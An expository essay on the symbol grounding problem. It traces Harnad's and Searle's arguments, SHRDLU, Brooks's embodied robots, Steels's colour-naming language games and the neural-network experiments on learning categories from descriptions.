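# Symbol grounding and deep networks trained on sensor data

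## What the symbol grounding problem is

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who build it and read its output. It grew out of the theory, dominant for several decades in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, roughly as a computer does. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) credited that theory with successes in artificial intelligence, but argued that it leaves out whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for.

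Colour words show how much the connection between words and things matters. The computer scientist Casey Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students what "red" means. They say it is a colour, or mention wavelengths, numerical colour codes or cells in the eye. A small child knows none of this but can easily pick out red things, having learned the word by seeing things that people call red. Early language programs did not learn colour words this way.

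### A program for talking about blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970. He believed, as he wrote in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language* (1971), that a computer cannot deal reasonably with language unless it in some way understands the subject under discussion. He therefore chose a very small subject: a table, a box, some coloured blocks and pyramids, and a hand that could move them.

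*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a sample session with the program SHRDLU, in which a person types English sentences on a teletype while a television screen shows the scene. The user types "pick up a big red block". A green block is sitting on it, so SHRDLU moves the green block to a free spot and then lifts the red one. When the user asks why it did something, and then asks why again, the program works back through its chain of goals until it prints "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO". The user also defines a new word, "steeple", as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU builds one.

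SHRDLU's scene was a list of statements, with no physical table, hand or camera. The list included `(IS B1 BLOCK)`, `(COLOR-OF B1 RED)` and `(SUPPORT B1 B2)`, which a reader takes to mean that object B1 is a block, that it is red, and that it holds up B2. The program's dictionary linked the English word "red" to the token `RED`. When asked for a red block, the program only compared tokens to find any name X such that the list contained both `(IS X BLOCK)` and `(COLOR-OF X RED)`. SHRDLU never had to tell red things from green ones, because its programmer had already specified which objects were red.

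In the 1973 account, Winograd notes that he replaced some of SHRDLU's internal names with more readable ones for publication. This was safe because the names made no difference to the machine. If `RED` became `G47` in every statement, rule and dictionary entry, SHRDLU would move the same blocks and print the same replies, though people would find the program harder to read.

Programs like this are what Harnad calls symbol systems, which he defines in eight parts. A symbol system consists of physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, whose shapes are arbitrary (nothing about the letters R, E, D is red). Explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens, govern how the tokens combine and recombine. The rules operate only on the tokens' shapes, not their meanings. The system contains both simple tokens and strings built from them. Finally, a person can systematically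 assign meanings to the whole system, including every token, string and rule.

A thermostat does not meet the requirement that rules be explicit. It can be described as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the device does not contain that rule as a string that could be combined with others.

Because a symbol system is by definition something people can read as meaningful, the fact that SHRDLU's statements make sense to a reader is no evidence that they mean anything to SHRDLU. Philosophers distinguish between intrinsic and derived meaning. A state has intrinsic meaning if it means something whether or not anyone interprets it; the usual sort of example is a person's thought that the kettle is hot. Derived meaning depends on an interpreter, as the meaning of the words in a book does. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) adds the example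 of ants whose movements happen to form words in the sand, which mean nothing until a person reads them.

### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

Ten years before Harnad's paper, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program could never give a machine more than derived meaning. He objected to "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, but not to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never says so. Searle added that the same argument would apply to SHRDLU.

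Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the characters of one batch with those of another purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script (background information about, say, restaurants), a story and a set of questions, and they call the characters he hands back answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, and his argument rests on comparing the two cases. In English he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only that one squiggle follows another. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program for answering such questions, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that if a computer's symbols seem to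 mean something, the meaning comes entirely from its programmers and users.

*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarizes Searle's argument as two premises and a conclusion. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

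Most critics accept that the man in the room doesn't know Chinese but dispute what follows from that. According to the "systems reply", the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work entirely in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. A later version of the reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply, avoids this answer. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The philosopher David Cole points out that the replies would not describe Searle, the man in the room, because his memories and opinions play no part in them. If running the program produces any understanding, it belongs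 to someone other than Searle, and his own ignorance is poor evidence about what that someone understands. This objection seems sound, but it does not show that the room contains any understanding.

Harnad's own example avoids the question of who in the room understands. Suppose you have to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each character you look up is defined by other characters, and looking those up leads only to more characters. He illustrates this with an entry that defines the character for "zebra" using the characters for "horse" and "stripes", which doesn't help a reader who knows neither. He compares the search to a merry-go-round that never stops at what anything means.

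He calls this version difficult but not impossible, because cryptologists do sometimes decipher dead languages from text alone. They use word frequencies and guesses about what an ancient people was likely to write about, but above all they rely on already having a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world. In the version he thinks impossible, you have to learn Chinese from the dictionary as your first language, with no other language to translate into and no experience of the things the words refer to. He argues that this is much closer to the position of a purely symbolic model of the mind.

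SHRDLU has the same circularity on a small scale. Its dictionary defines a cube as a `BLOCK` that is `EQUIDIMENSIONAL`, and those tokens lead only to further tokens. Winograd saw this but did not consider it a defect, because he held that the meaning of any concept depends on its connections with all the other concepts in the model. Philosophers of language still defend related views. The dispute with Harnad is over whether such connections, however many there are, can determine what any of the concepts is about. One reason for doubt is that swapping `RED` and `GREEN` throughout SHRDLU would leave the pattern of connections unchanged.

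In a footnote, Harnad extends the claim beyond dictionaries. The task would be "just as impossible", he writes, for a learner with access to all Chinese-language literature, including its computer programs and anything else that people can write down in symbols. No one could test this in 1990, but large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, now come close to being such learners, and they write fluent Chinese. Harnad was therefore wrong if the impossible task was to produce the right symbols in reply to other symbols. Fluency doesn't settle whether the symbols can mean something to the learner, because the man in Searle's room also gives fluent replies without understanding Chinese.

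In another footnote, Harnad says that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. Someone who wants an automated dictionary doesn't need its symbols to mean anything to the dictionary itself. Harnad suspected that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, but that is a separate claim to be tested by experiment. The usefulness of today's AI systems therefore doesn't count against his argument, and a lack of intrinsic meaning would not by itself make them less useful.

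### From symbols to vectors

SHRDLU's programmer wrote its statements and rules by hand. A deep network gets its working parts from training. It is a program made up of many layers of simple units, each of which takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function f:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

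A common choice of f changes negative totals to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The weights usually start random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output for each example with the correct output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many examples, the weights come to suit the task without anyone choosing them individually.

The outputs of a layer form a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. A photograph is already a list of numbers when it enters the network, giving the amounts of red, green and blue light at each point. Each layer turns one list into another, and a network that learns to sort photographs of animals ends up producing similar lists for different pictures of horses. Text must first be converted into numbers. A language model breaks a sentence into words and parts of words, such as "-ing", and looks up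 a vector for each. The numbers in these vectors are also learned. The model then estimates which piece of text will come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next more probable. A vector of three numbers can be pictured as a point in a room, and a longer vector as a point in a space with more dimensions. Words that appear in similar contexts end up close together in that space.

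Neural networks do not look much like symbol systems, and Harnad said so about the networks of his day. Their internal patterns were not broken down and recombined by formal rules, so they did not meet his definition of one, and he listed freedom from the symbol grounding problem among their strengths. But the networks he had in mind sorted sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face a slightly altered form of the problem, which they call the vector grounding problem. They ask how vectors, which the network handles only as numbers, can be about things in the world without relying on human interpreters for that connection.

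The individual numbers in a network's vectors matter as little as the letters in `RED`. Suppose a layer produces a vector *h* and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix *W*. If we rotate every such vector by a matrix *R* and replace *W* by *WR*⁻¹, practically every number in the vector changes, but the next layer computes exactly what it did before. This is because (*WR*⁻¹)(*Rh*) = *Wh*. Rotation does preserve the distances between vectors, which give the network information about similarity that SHRDLU could not get from the shapes of its tokens. In a language model, the vector for "horse" lies nearer to "mule" than to "teapot" because of how people write about horses. Whether these distances can connect any of the vectors to actual horses is the same dispute that arose over Winograd's web of concepts, on a far larger scale.

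A photocopy means what the author of the original meant, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's sentences often can't get their meaning this way from the people who wrote its training text. The model mostly produces sentences nobody has written before, so there is often no author to whom one could trace the meaning. They ask only whether the states inside a network could be about anything in their own right, not whether the network understands, has beliefs or is conscious. Searle put his argument in terms of understanding, so a reply that answers their question may not answer his argument.

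### Five senses of "grounding"

People who call a system grounded or ungrounded may mean quite different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of the word, and SHRDLU is a convenient test case for each.

| Sense | What it connects | Example | In SHRDLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world it is about | "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city | Absent: there were no real blocks for `B1` to be about |
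| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and the system's own sensory and motor representations | "Football" and the sight of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the movement of kicking | Absent: no camera and no arm |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" and "male" | Present: "cube" leads to `BLOCK` and `EQUIDIMENSIONAL` |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what they are saying | Asking someone to repeat a garbled remark | Present in a simple form: the program objects that it cannot tell which pyramid the user means |
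| Epistemic | Language and a store of information | MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, searching its rules about blood infections before suggesting a diagnosis | Present: the program answers from its list of statements |

A "representation" here is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. Beliefs, patterns of activity in the visual cortex, and vectors in a network can all be representations in this sense.

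On this count SHRDLU had three of the five kinds of grounding, and the symbol grounding problem still applied to it in full. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude more generally that only referential grounding bears on the problem, because the other four kinds connect representations with other representations. A definition connects a word to other words. A database entry must already have a meaning before it can give one to a symbol, and two speakers can settle on a shared interpretation only if each already has something to interpret. They allow one exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit, so relations to other expressions could be enough to give them meaning.

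Harnad's own solution is that elementary words must name categories learned through the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière classify this as sensorimotor grounding and reject it as insufficient, because linking the word "horse" to a visual representation of horses doesn't explain what makes that representation about horses. Harnad already had an answer, since he took the link from object to sensory representation to be simply causal, as when light from a horse falls on an eye. Both sides require a connection to the world, but they disagree about whether causation through the senses is enough to make one.

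The ambiguity extends well beyond philosophy. An engineer who advertises a chatbot as "grounded" in a company's documents means epistemic grounding, which SHRDLU had in 1970. Two researchers can agree on every fact about a robot that finds red blocks with a camera and still disagree about whether its word "red" is grounded, because one is asking whether the word connects to the robot's vision and the other is asking what makes that vision about red things.

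## What embodied AI achieved before deep learning, and what it lacked

SHRDLU had neither a camera nor an arm, and an obvious remedy was to build machines with both. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a real or simulated body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for it in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He complained that AI researchers worked on reasoning and assumed that someone else's vision system would one day supply the symbols to reason about. In a standard puzzle about monkeys and bananas, the program receives a description of the boxes, the bananas and which objects are above others. A robot that had to decide whether the bananas were rotten would need a quite different description, so Brooks doubted that one general-purpose vision system could serve every task.

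### Robots without a model of the world

Brooks based his alternative on his physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. In practice, a robot had to get everything it knew from its own sensors and express every goal as movement. Typed questions and answers like SHRDLU's did not count. Once he accepted this, he found he hardly needed symbolic representations. SHRDLU modeled its table as a list of statements, but a robot in a real office would have to keep such a list correct while people moved things. Brooks preferred to have the robot sense the office directly, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the challenge is to sense it in the right way and often enough.

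He built his robots in layers. Each layer runs all the way from sensors to motors and produces some behaviour, and engineers add new layers without altering the ones that already work. His first robot, Allen, measured distances by sonar. In its lowest layer, every echo acted as a force pushing the robot away, and the force weakened with the square of the distance:

$$F = -\sum_i \frac{u_i}{d_i^2}$$

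Here *d*ᵢ is the distance to the object that returned echo *i*, and *u*ᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing towards it. If *F* was large enough, Allen moved in its direction, so it would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached and then move away. A wandering layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds and added it to the force from the obstacles. A third layer steered towards distant places, tracking Allen's actual movement and correcting the heading when obstacle avoidance pushed it off course.

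A command from a higher layer blocked the matching command from a lower layer and took its place. In most of the robots, the block lasted less than a tenth of a second, so the lower layer regained control as soon as the higher one stopped sending commands.

A more ambitious robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its behaviours sent no messages to one another. A laser-based can finder drove the wheels until the arm was in line with a can, and the arm's behaviours started reaching when they detected that the wheels had stopped. Once the arm's own sensors had located the can, the hand moved until it had a finger on each side. The can then interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, and any interruption made the hand close. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the robot would grip it and pull back its arm as if it had found the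 can itself. Because the program did not depend on events happening in a set order, Herbert coped with cluttered desks and unplanned opportunities.

The same design left little that a word could be grounded in. Herbert's laser finder responded to can-like shapes, but its output went only to the wheels, while the hand closed on anything that broke the beam. The wheels and the hand shared no single state for cans that a language program could have linked to the word "can". Another program from Brooks's laboratory made a robot follow moving things, including a black trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. Brooks notes that the program did not contain "the notion of an identifiable object", although to an onlooker it followed objects very well.

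A robot called Toto came closer to symbol grounding. Whenever it recognised a new landmark, an unused part of its network became the marker for that place and formed links to the markers of neighbouring places. The linked markers made up a map, and a person could send Toto to a place on it by pressing a button. Each marker could have been given a place name. But Toto recognised only the types of landmark its programmers had written detectors for, such as walls, corridors and clutter.

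Brooks expected language to come later and fairly easily. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to get from single cells to animals that move and sense well, whereas writing is less than five thousand years old. He inferred that language and reasoning must be rather simple once an animal can get about in a changing world. He rejected the alternative explanation, that the invention of symbols sped everything up, because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. That comparison is good evidence about how to get around a room but weak evidence about language, which none of his robots had.

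Three years later, in *The Engineering of Physical Grounding*, Brooks (1993) treated the matter as an open engineering question. He proposed building an almost humanoid system with moving eyes, hearing and a dextrous hand. He asked whether it could combine patterns of sensor and motor activity into abstractions useful for recognising things by sight, and whether it could then turn those abstractions into symbols. He expected each question to take a major effort to answer.

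### Robots that invented their own words

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, the AI researcher Luc Steels (2008) calls a symbol grounded if there is a method, such as a program that sorts camera data, for deciding which things in the world the symbol applies to. By that standard, AI had grounded symbols in the early 1970s, when a robot called Shakey could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But Steels accepts that the meanings came from Shakey's designers, who had worked out what should count as "big" and as a "pyramid" and programmed it in.

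He makes a similar objection to robots that learn words from labelled examples, because people choose the examples and supply words from an existing human language. He required his own robots to produce both the categories and the words for themselves. They did this by playing what he calls language games. In the colour guessing game, two humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall walk up to a table with coloured samples on it. A round goes as follows:

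1. One robot, chosen at random, becomes the speaker and picks a sample as its topic.
2. The speaker looks for a colour category that covers the topic but none of the other samples. A category is a region around a prototype, which is a stored reference colour. If no category will do, the speaker adds a new prototype.
3. The speaker utters its word for that category. If it has no word yet, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima".
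4. The hearer looks up the word in its own vocabulary, finds the category stored with it, and points to the sample that fits.
5. The round succeeds if the hearer has pointed to the speaker's topic. Both robots then raise the score of the link between that word and that category, and lower the scores of competing links. After a failure, the link loses score, and the hearer uses the feedback to guess what an unfamiliar word meant.

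The robots compute how well a colour fits a category with radial basis functions, whose usual form is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-p\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *x* is the colour of the sample, *p* is the prototype and *σ* sets the width of the region. The value is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the colours grow further apart. The robots score their categories as well as their words, so a category that keeps leading to successful rounds gains ground.

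Steels reports a run with 20 agents, which needed far fewer robots because a robot can load a different agent's software for each game. The agents started with no categories and no words. They used successful words more, which made those words succeed more often, until the whole population shared a vocabulary and succeeded in almost every game. Agents that only practised telling samples apart, without talking, learned to do so, but their categories differed much more from one agent to another, so talking helped to align the categories. The categories also depended on the samples, and a table with only shades of blue led to very fine distinctions among blues.

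On this evidence Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved. No one had programmed the agents' categories or words, or taught them with labelled examples, and agents whose words did not connect with the samples would have pointed to the right one only by chance. The games did link words to things outside the program, which SHRDLU did not. If an engineer reconnected "wabado" to the wrong prototype in one of the robots, that robot would start pointing at the wrong samples.

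The designers had nevertheless supplied a good deal. They wrote the software for avoiding obstacles, tracking, grasping and extracting colour features from camera images. They also wrote the game's script, including its turns and pointing, and the rules for inventing words and updating scores. They chose the samples and decided that a round succeeds when the hearer picks the speaker's topic. In the discussion printed with his chapter, Steels agreed that "the fundamental hardware of all these mechanisms" was innate. When another participant, Friedemann Pulvermüller, asked what the agents gain by aligning their words, Steels answered that communication would fail without alignment. But the only consequence of failure for the agents was a lower score, under a rule the designers had written.

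Steels's robots did ground their colour words, in his limited sense of the term. But colour is an easy case, because a camera already measures it in a few numbers, and the region around one point in that space makes a reasonable category. This method would not work on raw images of dogs, since two photographs of the same dog from different angles may have hardly any pixel values in common. Steels's agents learned where to draw boundaries among features, but not which features to extract.

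### Learning an action from a description

People learn many words from other words. Someone who knows "horse" and "horn" can learn "unicorn" from a description alone. *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer* (Cangelosi and Riga, 2006) tested whether a robot could extend its abilities in the same way. The study simulated two robots, each with two jointed arms and a wheeled base. One, the demonstrator, performed actions programmed by hand. A small neural network controlled the other, the imitator. The network had 26 input units, one for each possible word, eight units in its middle layer, and eight outputs that set the forces on the joints and wheels.

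Training began with eight basic actions, such as `CLOSE_LEFT_ARM` and `MOVE_FORWARD`. The demonstrator performed an action while the imitator received the action's name. At each of 100 time steps, an algorithm compared the two robots' joint angles and estimated the forces that would bring the imitator closer to the demonstrator's posture. Training then adjusted the network's weights so that its output moved closer to those forces.

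The imitator then learned five new words from descriptions instead of demonstrations. `GRAB`, for example, was described as `CLOSE_LEFT_ARM` and `CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM`. The network first ran on `CLOSE_LEFT_ARM` and stored the resulting forces without moving the robot. It then ran on `GRAB` and was trained to output the stored forces. The same steps were repeated for `CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM`. In a final stage, the imitator learned three more words defined in terms of these, such as `CARRY`, which was `GRAB` and `MOVE_FORWARD`.

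The imitator learned all sixteen actions. When it received the word `PULL`, which no one had demonstrated, it pressed both arms against an object and rolled backwards, dragging the object with it. Cangelosi and Riga measured the difference between the two robots' joint angles at the end of each movement. The average error was 0.08 for the basic actions, 0.05 for the five words built from them and 0.09 for the last three, and the pattern held in all ten runs with different random starting weights. The arms' paths were less accurate than their final positions, especially for the words furthest removed from the demonstrations.

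A description can pass on a link between words and movements if its words are already linked to movements. It is less clear how much this proves about grounding, because the simulation greatly simplified the robot's contact with the world. The imitator read the demonstrator's joint angles directly instead of working them out by watching. Its network received only words, so `GRAB` would have produced the same movement with or without an object between the arms. Unlike Herbert, which could detect a can but had no word for it, this robot could not detect anything to grab. The researchers also divided the network's middle layer into groups serving different joints, because earlier work had found this necessary for learning combinations.

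### How much may a designer build in?

Each of these robots depended on something its designers provided. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi tried to define how much help is allowed with what they call the zero semantical commitment condition. A solution may not start with any meanings already installed in the machine, and no one who already has meanings may load them in from outside. The machine may have other resources, including sensors, motors, algorithms and procedures for learning.

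Taddeo and Floridi (2005) argued that a solution to the symbol grounding problem must not build meanings into the system or supply them from outside. They applied this condition to eight proposals published between 1990 and 2003, by Harnad, Mayo, Sun, Davidsson, Vogt, Rosenstein and Cohen, Billard and Dautenhahn, and Varshavskaya, and concluded that all eight fail.

| Proposal | Where the meaning should come from | What Taddeo and Floridi say it takes for granted |
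|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Neural networks find the features that members of a category share | Labelled examples or, without labels, built-in biases and a person who checks the result |
| Mayo | The robot forms whatever categories its tasks require | The criteria for what serves a task |
| Sun | A program learns by trial and error which actions reach its goals | The goals, rewards and punishments |
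| Davidsson | Machine learning builds up descriptions that a vision system can match | The terms of description, or examples that a person has already sorted |
| Vogt | Two robots play a guessing game like Steels's | Symbols that already mean something to the robots |
| Rosenstein and Cohen | A robot groups its actions by how its distance from things changes over time | The coordinate system in which it plots distance against time |
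| Billard and Dautenhahn | Eight simulated agents imitate a ninth | A teacher with a complete vocabulary |
| Varshavskaya | The robot head Kismet learns to ask for objects by name | Built-in drives and a trainer who pairs words with objects |

Brooks's robots avoid the symbol grounding problem only because they have no symbols to ground. Taddeo and Floridi argue that this postpones the problem, which would return as soon as such a robot needed even a simple language.

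Some of Taddeo and Floridi's verdicts are more convincing than others. The teacher in Billard and Dautenhahn's simulation plainly brings in a ready-made vocabulary. So does Kismet's trainer, who says "green" while showing the robot a green object, which they compare with loading a table of words and their meanings. It is harder to see what meaning enters through a graph of distance against time, which looks like one of the procedures that the condition allows. It is also harder to see what meaning enters a network that finds patterns in unlabelled data. Its biases help determine which patterns it finds, but a bias towards certain patterns isn't yet a meaning. Checking the network after training adds nothing to what is inside it.

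Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*. It starts with a simple machine whose internal states correlate with its actions, as when a sensor linked to the wheels keeps the machine moving along a wall. Those states serve as the first, rudimentary meanings of its symbols. Because the machine has no goal, they argue that no one has built meaning into it through a purpose.

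The philosopher Vincent Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, replies that no proposal can meet the condition, including Taddeo and Floridi's. A symbol has a meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it, and without goals nothing counts as right or wrong, because nothing can succeed or fail. If the wall-following machine has goals, they came from its designer or were there from the start, so it breaks the condition by the standard that Taddeo and Floridi apply to others. If it has none, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, which they agree has no meanings. Animals would also fail the condition, since they inherit their goals through evolution.

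Müller also criticizes Steels. The designers define what counts as success in the robots' game, and he asks for whom it is a success. He allows that the system partly models what language does, but compares it to a model of lactation, which doesn't produce milk. He recommends dividing the grounding problem in two. The "easy" problem is to explain and reproduce in machines the abilities that meaning gives and the function it serves. The "hard" problem is to explain how anything physical can give rise to meaning, which he ties to conscious experience. Steels's robots offer an answer only to the easy problem, which Müller thinks is the one worth working on.

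Müller's argument against the condition seems right, but it doesn't rule out a weaker condition. He notes that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no symbols, so having a goal is not the same as having a meaning. A weaker condition could therefore let designers build in goals, as evolution does for animals, but forbid ready-made categories and word meanings. It would allow the reward in Sun's program and the scoring rule in Steels's game, but not Shakey's definition of a pyramid or Toto's corridor detector.

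### The missing categories

Engineers could easily supply goals but had difficulty getting from raw sensor data to categories such as dog, cup or door. Steels recalls that by the late 1970s AI researchers knew the necessary methods would be too complicated and context-dependent to write by hand. Most of them therefore turned to machine learning. Brooks kept writing his robots' behaviours by hand, and in 1990 he listed constructing new ones automatically among the problems he still had to solve. The learning systems in Steels's games and in Cangelosi and Riga's simulation began work only after designers had reduced the world to colour features or joint angles.

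These robots lacked an internal state with four properties. The robot would have to learn the state from its own raw sensor data, without a person choosing the features or supplying the labels. The state would have to stay much the same when the same kind of thing appeared from another angle, at another distance or in different light, but change when a different kind of thing appeared, even one that looked similar. The robot would also have to be able to rely on the same state for many purposes, such as using the word "cup", looking for a cup and reaching for it.

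## Harnad's view: words need categories learned through the senses

Harnad's 1990 paper had already described an internal state much like the one these robots lacked, which he called a categorical representation. It was central to his solution to the symbol grounding problem. He argued that words for basic categories connect to the world through states shaped by sensory experience, and that other words connect through descriptions that use the basic ones.

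### Icons, categories and symbols

Harnad began by distinguishing two abilities: discriminating, which is judging whether two things are the same or different, and how different, and identifying, which is giving a thing the name shared by everything of its kind. A person who has never heard of horses can see that a horse looks more like a mule than like a giraffe, but can't identify it as a horse without knowing which animals count as horses.

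Harnad proposed that discrimination relies on iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. The icon of a horse would preserve the shape the horse casts on the retina. The system would compare two horses by laying one icon over the other and measuring how much they differ.

Harnad argued that icons alone are not enough to identify things. A horse casts a different shape on the eye whenever it turns, moves away or lowers its head, so there are endlessly many horse icons, and they shade gradually into the icons of mules and donkeys. Comparing a new icon with an old one shows how alike they are, but not where horses end and mules begin. Harnad allowed that icons might be enough in a world where all the kinds of things anyone needed to sort were very different from each other. In the actual world, a system has to discard most of the icon and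 keep only the "invariant features" that separate members of a category from the things it might confuse them with. These features make up the categorical representation. Which ones the system needs depends on the alternatives, since long ears distinguish a donkey from a horse but not from a rabbit.

In Harnad's view, neither kind of representation means anything yet. An icon, like a camera image, stands for a horse only to someone who interprets it. A system that reliably produced the word "horse" when shown horses would have only "an inert taxonomy". Its "horse" would not be a claim that something is a horse, because the system could not deny that something is a horse or say anything else about horses. Names become symbols only when rules combine them into statements that can be true or false.

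Suppose that a system has learned to identify horses and stripes by their features and has a name for each. It can then acquire a new name from a string of symbols:

$$\text{“zebra”} = \text{“horse”} \;\&\; \text{“stripes”}$$

Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this definition to recognise the first one they met. SHRDLU's definition of a steeple led only to other tokens, whereas this one leads to detectors that respond to horses and stripes. Harnad thought the rest of a language could be built from such combinations, with a few logical words such as "not" and "all". He held that some words must be basic, though not necessarily "horse".

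Harnad's system is not a pure symbol system, because what it does with its tokens depends on more than their shapes. Swapping `RED` and `GREEN` throughout SHRDLU changed nothing, but swapping "horse" and "turtle" in the definition of "zebra", while leaving the detectors alone, would make Harnad's system call striped turtles zebras. Harnad contrasts his design with the standard reply from defenders of symbolic models, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the symbol system to the world "in the right way". That reply treats the senses as additions to a mind that is already complete. Harnad answers that finding the right connection is nearly the whole problem of cognition.

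### The job he gave to neural networks

Harnad acknowledged that he had not explained how a system finds the invariant features, and he suggested that a neural network could do it. The network would receive icons along with feedback about their names. Training would strengthen the features and combinations of features that go with each name until the network stopped confusing categories. The result would always be provisional, since a new lookalike could force the network to find better features.

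Some philosophers doubted that members of a category share features the senses could detect. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that no single feature is common to everything people call a game, and critics extended the point to categories such as "horse", saying that all views of all horses have no feature in common. Harnad replied that people do sort horses correctly from what reaches their eyes, so the features must be there, and "no one has yet looked for them properly". This shows that the eye receives enough information to pick out horses, but not, as he wanted to show, that all views of them share a feature. The information might consist of many cues, none present in every view, and a network could still use it by weighing the cues together. Harnad noted in 1990 that the power of networks to learn such things "remains to be tested".

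Harnad proposed two tests of success, one formal and one behavioural. The system must meet all eight conditions in his definition of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. SHRDLU passes the formal test but fails the behavioural one, while a network that only sorts pictures fails the formal test. Harnad argued that if a system passed both, its own abilities would determine what its symbols mean, without an outside interpreter.

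Almost all of this account concerns perception. In a footnote, Harnad sets motor skills aside, though he says they are no doubt as important as perceptual ones. He assumes that his account of the senses will carry over to movement, and that much of motor control might not be cognitive. He later gave movement a much larger role.

### Learning from examples and from descriptions

Harnad describes two ways to connect a word to its referent, which he calls direct and indirect grounding. In direct grounding, a learner deals with the things the word names, making mistakes and getting corrective feedback, until the learner can detect the features that distinguish them from other things. In indirect grounding, the learner understands a description of those things. This works only if the words in the description are already grounded for that learner.

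In *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2000) tested whether a neural network could go from learning categories directly to learning them from descriptions. They called direct learning "toil" and learning from descriptions "theft", because the learner gains a category that someone else worked for. The paper came before Cangelosi and Riga's simulated robot and used pictures instead of movements.

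Ten small networks each had an artificial retina of 49 units, one input unit for each name, and a middle layer of only five units through which everything passed. The training had several stages:

1. The networks sorted 256 images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, which varied in size and position, by producing the largest example of each shape.
2. They learned to produce the shape's name as well.
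3. They learned the words "symmetric" and "asymmetric" without seeing any images. The input was a pair of names, such as "circle" and "symmetric", and the network had to reproduce both.

The researchers then showed the networks images alone. Eight of the ten gave the right new word for every shape at least half the time, and 92 per cent of all their answers were correct. Control networks that had skipped the second stage, and so had never connected the shapes' names to images, scored 63 per cent. The result is positive but hard to interpret, because a network guessing between two words would be right about half the time. Circles and squares were also already close together in the middle layer before any naming began, which made "symmetric" easier to learn.

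A second experiment followed Harnad's example. The networks learned "horse", "turtle", "stripes" and "spots" from pictures, and then learned from names alone that a horse with stripes is a "zebra" and a turtle with spots is a "sportoise". Eight of ten networks passed when first shown the new animals, and no control network did. Cangelosi and colleagues report that 83 per cent of the trained networks' answers were correct, against 7 per cent of the controls'. The 7 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual networks, in which six controls called the striped horse "zebra" more than half the time. But none of those six ever named the spotted turtle correctly, so they may have answered "zebra" to everything.

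Learning also changed the middle layer as Harnad's account predicts. Activity there became more similar for images of the same shape and more distinct for images of different shapes. People show a matching effect, which psychologists call categorical perception. For example, people can tell a green from a blue more easily than they can tell apart two shades of green that differ by the same amount.

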